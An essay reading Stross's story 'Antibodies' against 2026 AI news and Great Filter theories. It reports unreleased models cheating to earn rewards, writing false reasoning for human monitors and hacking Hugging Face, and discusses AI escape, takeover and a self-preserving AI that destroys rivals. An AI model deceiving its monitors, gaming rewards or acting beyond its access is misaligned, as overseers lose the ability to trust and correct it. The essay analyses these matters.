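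It is also unclear how much of recent progress came from algorithms. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes advances at the frontier mainly to larger training runs, though it finds that the computation needed for more modest abilities fell by up to 8,000-fold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, concludes instead that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the figure. Estimates that are too high lead people to credit computing power with gains that came from algorithms, so Kaplan's account of Anthropic's own models deserves more weight. However, it covers only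 one company and does not attribute the gains to a single algorithm.

The most recent data show a sharp acceleration. In November OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Nine months at the new rate equal more than five years at the old one. Yudkowsky's side would expect this kind of change, and it happened over months. But the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so better training on code could explain part of it, and 13 models are too few to show whether the change came in one step or several.

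OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the figures as part of a proposal to slow down. Companies would agree on limits for this measure and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him admitting that the data help competitors see where OpenAI stands. Kaplan published Anthropic's curve in reply and wrote that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Such limits can work if each step of progress is small enough to measure before the next one arrives. They would not have helped against Geoff's AI, because there is no pause between its training and release.

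One of these objections would not apply to a practical proof of P = NP, because the resulting algorithm would run on existing computers. The transformer is therefore an imperfect guide to what Durant's theorem would do. But no discovery in AI so far has had an effect like the theorem's, and the sixfold annual gains are no reason to expect such a discovery.

### Secret laboratories

Christiano's argument assumes that weaker systems change the world before stronger ones arrive. They can't if their makers keep them secret, and by late 2026 some of the most capable systems were secret. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some employees wanted to keep future models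 inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Their reasons included models that cheat to earn rewards in training and models that hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for human monitors. Unreleased models had also hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Keeping such a model inside a company would reduce misuse by outsiders, but it would not prevent an escape like the one in Stross's story, where the AIs begin in closed government laboratories. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

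Four days later Basu and Sabin reported speculation that companies were withholding mathematical results too. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was "virtually certain" that AI laboratories had unpublished cryptographic "bombshells". He was at least partly right. On 2 December the NSA and two other US government agencies announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, after showing it to outside experts and the government.

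VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the private conversations began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they had not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. It had also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which VandeHei likens to "a secret regulatory regime". On 7 December, Constantin (2026) relayed a Reuters report in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that all three companies had paused their cryptography work, and that new rules might require security clearances and let the NSA see findings first.

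The events of 2026 resemble the story, where the NSA seals off Durant's office and a friendly academic plays down the theorem. In both cases outsiders have to judge a reassurance without seeing the evidence for it. But Eve suspects that the spies found the shortcut themselves, whereas in 2026 the companies found the weaknesses and told the spies. Within months the NSA was publicly urging operators of classified and military networks to replace their encryption faster. These events support her suspicion that important results can exist before the public hears of them, but they do not show that such a result has started a takeoff.

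### Stross's later views

Stross later depicted a much slower takeoff in *Accelerando*, a novel he wrote between 2001 and 2005, which advances about a decade with each chapter. *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, an essay that excerpts the novel, recommends it to people who expect many competing AIs and a functioning economy, though it describes the outcome as unrealistically optimistic. Several dangers from "Antibodies" return in the novel, including images that crash human brains, but a simple filter reduces nine out of ten of these images to a mild headache. With decades to prepare, people build defences that nobody in Geoff's world has time to invent.

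By 2011 Stross doubted that either kind of takeoff would happen. His blog essay "Three arguments against the singularity" argued that people want tools that solve particular problems and have little use for a machine with a will of its own. He expected ethical objections to lead to regulation, and thought designers who did build a human-level AI would probably give it goals that left it uninterested in improving itself. His other arguments were that religious opposition and the need for a simulated body would hold back efforts to copy minds into computers, and that nobody could test the idea that our world is a simulation. Geoff would have rejected the first argument because he thinks competition decides what people build, regardless of what they want.

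That year Stross also said he would change his mind, and start stocking up on canned goods and ammunition, if someone showed him a household robot that could clean a toilet or sew a new hem on a pair of jeans.

In comments on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2025, Stross called current AI a hype bubble and belief in the singularity a remake of Christianity. By calling AI a bubble, he could have meant that investors were paying too much or that the technology could do much less than its makers said. The first claim may still prove right, since investors can overpay for something that works, as they did for railways. The second looks much less plausible since November 2026, when an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. An unreleased version of Claude had helped to find it, and the proof of VP ≠ VNP followed within days. The comparison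 with Christianity may explain why the idea of a singularity appeals to people, but it has no bearing on whether AI can improve itself.

His 2011 argument about what people want has held up better in one respect, since companies do train their models to be obedient assistants. But they also made the models general, and Kaplan now treats unsupervised self-improvement as something companies must prevent. Stross had expected the warning to come from housework, but the results that alarmed people in 2026 came from mathematics, as they do in "Antibodies".

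## The agents, their god and the Great Filter

Stross's agents expected trouble from mathematics and had spent years trying to slow it down. Eve's research council was a good place to steer clever people away from the subject. Besides the sabotage at Microsoft and Mallet's religious campaigns, the agents spread propaganda that AI is hard to build. On the train, Eve admits that these efforts weren't enough.

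### Too many routes

Some of the sabotage may have made matters worse. The security holes did, because they left computers open to an escaped AI. Geoff also has doubts about obstructing Babbage. If the agents had left him alone, he might have developed computers by tinkering, and the agents might have persuaded mathematicians to ignore computers as "brute engineering".

Eve's wish that the agents had killed Alan Turing "a couple of years earlier" suggests that they did kill him. She also regrets not burning his draft paper on O-machines, imaginary computers that can consult an oracle about questions no program can answer. In real history Turing described the general-purpose computer in 1936 and died in 1954, so killing him two years earlier would have been far too late to prevent this. Killing him in 1935 would not have achieved much either. Turing was answering David Hilbert's question of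 whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable. Alonzo Church published an equivalent answer a few months before him, and Emil Post independently described almost the same machine in 1936.

Geoff attributes the failure to "just too many routes to a catastrophic breakthrough". Durant's theorem is one route and computing with DNA is another. In Saturday's newspapers he finds programs that write programs and a Tokyo laboratory trying to wire a million chips into a network as clever as a cat. If the agents have a 90% chance of blocking each route, independently of the others, they have a 35% chance of blocking all of them when there are ten and a 0.5% chance when there are fifty.

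A measure that blocked many routes at once would work better. Geoff imagines a world with advanced chips and nanotechnology where nobody ever thought of the general-purpose computer, but in this timeline people did long ago. He also suggests dropping a nuclear bomb on the NSA's headquarters in Maryland, or releasing a worm to take down the internet. Eve replies that the secret laboratories don't connect their machines to the internet, and that bombing all of them wouldn't stop other people from asking the same questions.

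### Plutonium in the bathtub

Geoff's comparison of AI to plutonium made in the bath assumes that somebody is bound to wonder what plutonium can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar image in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew that until physicists did the research. Bostrom imagines a case he calls "easy nukes", in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Among billions of people a few would want to destroy a city, and no ordinary police force could stop them all. He hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, somebody will eventually discover something that almost certainly devastates civilisation, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and coordinating governments.

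*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) calculates how long technical civilisations would last if many people could use a destructive technique. If a million people can use it, and each has one chance in a billion of doing so in any year, the yearly risk is one in a thousand, and half of all such civilisations would be gone after about 700 years. Geoff's case is worse than this one and Bostrom's, because his bathtub chemist could cause an outbreak without wanting to hurt anybody. If curiosity raised each person's chance to one in a million, the same million people would cause about one outbreak a year, and half the civilisations would be gone in about eight months.

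Bostrom's remedy for easy nukes is surveillance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers intervene within minutes. Bostrom admits that a tyrant could use such a system. Hanson gives the main objection in *Two Types of Future Filters*. A world government strong enough to prevent every disaster might also stop its people from ever leaving their solar system, for fear that colonists would escape its control. Hanson admits that a permanent ban is unlikely, but he thinks the extinction of all life on Earth is unlikely too. He worries about too much coordination roughly as much as too little.

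Geoff would object for a different reason. He lists "ubiquitous automated surveillance" among the temptations that lead governments to build AI. Human officers could not watch billions of video feeds, so Bostrom's system needs capable software, and in Geoff's world that software is the danger. The AI in the story finds the agents through Edinburgh's traffic cameras.

Surveillance also works best against known recipes. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 that yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 because its designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert. Officials supervised the designers closely but didn't know what to look for.

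### Whose god?

At the end of *Antibodies*, Geoff goes home to "a god who really cares". Elsewhere in the story he uses "god" for AIs, calling the one behind the station cameras "an embryonic god" and telling the one in the interview room that "young gods" are all the same. So an AI probably rules the agents' home timeline. Stross doesn't confirm this or say whether the AI is their captor or their guardian, so both readings are inferences.

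On the darker reading, an older AI took over the agents' minds long ago and now uses them to remove its rivals. Geoff says that a young AI first kills any other AIs and eventually spreads into neighbouring timelines. An AI that already controlled one timeline would therefore have good reason to stop new ones before they spread that far. Geoff tells the AI that such expansion "can't be allowed", but he doesn't say who forbids it.

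The implants fit this reading well. Geoff says "We were given the operation" without saying who gave it. His name for them, "silent bicameral partners", probably alludes to the psychologist Julian Jaynes, who argued in 1976 that in ancient people one half of the brain issued commands and the other half heard them as the voices of gods. If so, Geoff's implant takes the role of the god, except that he cannot hear it. It can also act without him, as it did in the interview room.

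Eve introduces her question about where they were exposed with "The funniest thing". Sudden hilarity is the sign that an implant has detected an attack, so her implant may be treating the question itself as one. The phrase alone is weak evidence, because people also say it when nothing is wrong. Geoff's reaction is stronger evidence. He has analysed everything else that happened to him that weekend, yet he dismisses an obvious question about the device that just saved his life as too silly to consider.

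On the kinder reading, the home AI is benevolent and protects people from worse gods. The implants do save the agents, and a spacecraft comes for them even though their mission has failed. Outside this one subject, they seem free to argue, feel regret and start families. Home may be one of the Buddhist or Zoroastrian worlds that, by Geoff's account, tend to survive high technology. The title could also fit this reading, since antibodies can come from a vaccine, which trains the immune system with a harmless form of the disease. The home AI has a wormhole into this timeline but has apparently not taken it over, whereas Geoff would expect an ordinary AI to do so.

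If the vaccine theory were true, Eve's question would have a harmless answer, so the theory doesn't explain why she stops asking it. She might stop because thinking about the infection could revive it, but nothing in the story supports this. The home god's restraint fits either reading, since sending a few saboteurs may be the easiest way to suppress a rival. The story therefore gives good evidence that the god controls what the agents can think, but much weaker evidence about its motives, because it could be fond of them and still edit their thoughts. Any care it has doesn't seem to extend to the billions of people they leave behind. When Geoff sees that Walter, another agent, has brought his local wife and children, he suggests borrowing the boy as camouflage.

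In a later comment under *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, Stross wrote that another of his friendly-looking AIs, the novel's robot cat Aineko, looks like a pet only because that makes people easier to manipulate. He wrote that Aineko is "not benevolent" and that the human "survivors" in the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own purposes. The comment shows that a narrator's affection for an AI is poor evidence of its goodness in Stross's work, though it doesn't settle what he meant in "Antibodies", an earlier story.

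His novel *Singularity Sky* (2003) has a mature AI, the Eschaton, whose motive is explicit. Paul Lucas's review in Strange Horizons describes how it appears in the late twenty-first century and instantly scatters nine-tenths of humanity across thousands of light years. It insists that it isn't God, but it forbids travel into the past and destroys any civilisation that experiments with it, because somebody who changed the past could prevent the Eschaton from ever existing. As in "Antibodies", the AI relies partly on human saboteurs. Martin Springfield, one of the two main characters, secretly works for the Eschaton and sabotages a fleet that is trying to use time travel.

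The important difference is that Springfield knows who employs him and the Eschaton announces its rule to everyone. If the darker reading of "Antibodies" is right, the agents' god has the same interest in its own survival but hides it from them. *Singularity Sky* makes that reading more plausible, but it isn't proof, because Stross published the novel three years later.

### The quiet sky

Geoff's experience of many doomed histories resembles the Great Filter, a theory about why astronomers see no aliens. No reviewer or essayist appears to have published a reading of "Antibodies" as a Great Filter story, so this reading is also an inference.

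Hanson (1998) argues in *The Great Filter* that our descendants have a reasonable chance, within a million years, of spreading outward at nearly the speed of light and visibly changing whatever they reach. Yet none of the billion trillion stars in our past universe seems to have produced such an expansion, so at least one step between dead matter and expanding life must be far less likely than it looks. If the improbable steps are behind us, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, our prospects may be good. If they are ahead, something stops almost every civilisation like ours. Hanson concludes that discovering alien life would be bad news, since it would mean that the early steps were easy.

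He thought biology was the most likely explanation. He counted about nine difficult steps in evolution, added one for getting the right planet and one for not destroying ourselves soon, and assumed each had a 1% chance. The chance of passing all eleven is then one in 10²², which is small enough to account for 10²¹ empty stars.

In Hanson's terms, Geoff puts a large part of the filter just ahead of us, but his claim is too weak to explain much of the filter. He says that Jewish, Christian and Muslim worlds "generally" don't survive high technology. Even if AI ended 99% of all technological civilisations, that would account for a factor of only 100 out of the 10²¹ that Hanson needs. The survivors, including Geoff's Buddhist and Zoroastrian worlds, could still spread through space. His sample is also odd for this purpose because it consists of different histories of the Earth and includes no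 aliens.

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, made a more serious objection in *Light cone eating AI explosions are not filters* (2010). A superintelligent AI that destroyed its makers would presumably be better at colonising the stars than they were, so it cannot explain why the sky is empty. Bostrom had proposed in 2008 that a technology could be the filter if almost every advanced civilisation discovers it and almost every discovery ends in disaster. Geoff's AI meets both conditions, but Grace's argument adds a third, that the disaster must leave nothing behind that spreads. Geoff's AI does not meet this condition, since he describes it as "expanding at close to the speed of light, eating everything in its path".

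Her companion post, *SIA says AI is no big threat*, argues that if an AI explosion lies in our future, the whole filter must lie in our past, because we are about to get through it. Evidence that some of the filter lies ahead is therefore evidence against such an explosion. Grace adds that the self-indication assumption, a disputed rule that favours theories on which more observers share our situation, makes this conclusion much stronger. This doesn't mean AI is safe. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, a later LessWrong post on unfriendly AI (UFAI), points out that intelligent life might be almost impossibly rare and still have only a one in ten chance of surviving AI.

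### How much warning

Readers of that post replied that we should expect to see a quiet sky if such AIs exist. The front kills everyone it reaches, so only people it hasn't reached can look at the sky, and if it moves almost as fast as light, they will rarely see it coming.

Suppose an AI starts to expand a million light years away. The first light that could reveal it takes a million years to reach us. If the front of its expansion moves at 99% of the speed of light, it arrives after about 1,010,100 years, which leaves about 10,100 years of warning. At half the speed of light, the front takes two million years, which leaves a million years of warning.

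The same effect limits the number of places from which the AI can be seen. Its light fills a sphere that grows at speed c, and the AI has already taken a smaller sphere inside it that grows at speed v. The untouched share of the larger sphere is 1 − (v/c)³, ignoring the expansion of space.

| Speed of the front | Warning from a million light years away | Share of the lit region still untouched |
|---|---|---|
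| 0.5c | 1,000,000 years | 87.5% |
| 0.9c | 111,000 years | 27% |
| 0.99c | 10,100 years | 3% |
| 0.999c | 1,000 years | 0.3% |

So at 0.99c, no one is left in 97% of the places where the AI would be visible. But this reply only explains why the survivors see nothing, not why we survived so long. Many stars in our galaxy are billions of years older than the Sun. If AI explosions were common, one should have reached the Earth long before people evolved, and most civilisations with quiet skies would have lived much earlier than we do. Another reader made this point in the same discussion.

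Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) argue in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* that we are early. Suppose evolution must get through n difficult steps, each of which usually takes longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of finishing them all within a time T then grows as Tⁿ. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so more than 99% of advanced life should appear after today. They find that this conclusion fails only if there were fewer than three difficult steps and also no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 billion years.

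Their explanation is that "grabby" aliens, which expand fast and visibly change what they take, will soon have filled the universe. Civilisations like ours can only arise before then. Hanson and colleagues use the date humanity appeared, the number of difficult steps and the absence of visible aliens to estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years. They infer that the expansion must be very fast, since we would probably have noticed a slow one. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) adds that fast expanders must be very rare, or we would be unlikely to find ourselves here so late.

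On this model, AIs like Geoff's could be consuming distant galaxies now without our seeing them, but they couldn't be the Great Filter. Hanson and colleagues expect each grabby civilisation to end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, so very few ever arise. If nearly every civilisation that invents computers became an expanding AI, civilisations with computers would be about as rare, and the difficult steps would come before computers. Hanson and colleagues calculate that fewer than about one civilisation in 10,000 could become grabby if even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. A radio signal from a nearby star would therefore be evidence against Geoff's account of what usually happens.

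Travel between timelines makes the puzzle harder. Something that comes through a wormhole can arrive before any light that would reveal its approach, and Geoff believes there are infinitely many histories, some with AIs that want to colonise the others. Yet he has visited many that no such AI had overrun. An older AI that polices the rest would explain this. Hanson made a similar suggestion in 1998: if travel faster than light were possible, the first civilisation to expand might force its preference for an untouched universe on all latecomers. Geoff's employer may be doing much the same, which is another reason to favour the darker ending, though Stross never raises the question.

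### AI that never leaves home

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), the astronomer Michael Garrett avoids Grace's objection by proposing that AI ends civilisations before anything spreads. He argues that AI advances much faster than space travel, so a civilisation will meet superintelligence while it is still on one planet. Military AI might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a virus. He estimates that a civilisation broadcasts for only 100 to 200 years. Under optimistic assumptions about life, the galaxy produces one broadcasting civilisation every hundred years, so only one or two exist at any time. This would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

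Garrett's argument doesn't explain why nothing has spread through the galaxy. If one civilisation arose every hundred years, the galaxy would have produced about 100 million in ten billion years. If even one in a million of them left behind an AI that expanded, a hundred AIs would have done so. A nuclear war might destroy the machines along with their makers, but an AI that released a virus would survive. Garrett himself says that a machine civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration".

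Later papers mostly disagree about what the surviving machines would do. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that once a civilisation has probes that copy themselves, a later disaster at home is irrelevant to the puzzle. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Ivliev calculates that accelerating a ten-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar panels in space could collect in hours. Such probes could cross the galaxy in ten million years. Sergey Popov had suggested that rational AIs would see no point in galactic expansion. Ivliev replies that spare copies are a sensible precaution, and that a careful AI would spread without building anything conspicuous. Its machines would be much harder to see than Geoff's, but they should still have reached the Solar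 System. Ivliev concludes that no old civilisation within reach ever developed self-sustaining industry in space.

Dougan (2026) proposes in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* that falling birth rates end civilisations and that their machines, which never become conscious, then stop working. But a probe doesn't need consciousness to copy itself, any more than a bacterium does.

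The science fiction writer Auston Habershaw (2026) suggests a gentler end in *The Great (AI) Filter*, an essay about one of his own stories. He recalls a childhood joke that the holodeck, the *Star Trek* room that can simulate anything, would be humanity's last invention because nobody would ever want to leave it. That fate is closer to the "warm regard and comfort" that Geoff goes home to than to the AI he runs from. To explain the quiet sky, it would have to hold for every civilisation and every machine. Hanson had already objected in 1998 that even people addicted to virtual reality would want more matter and energy to build better computers.
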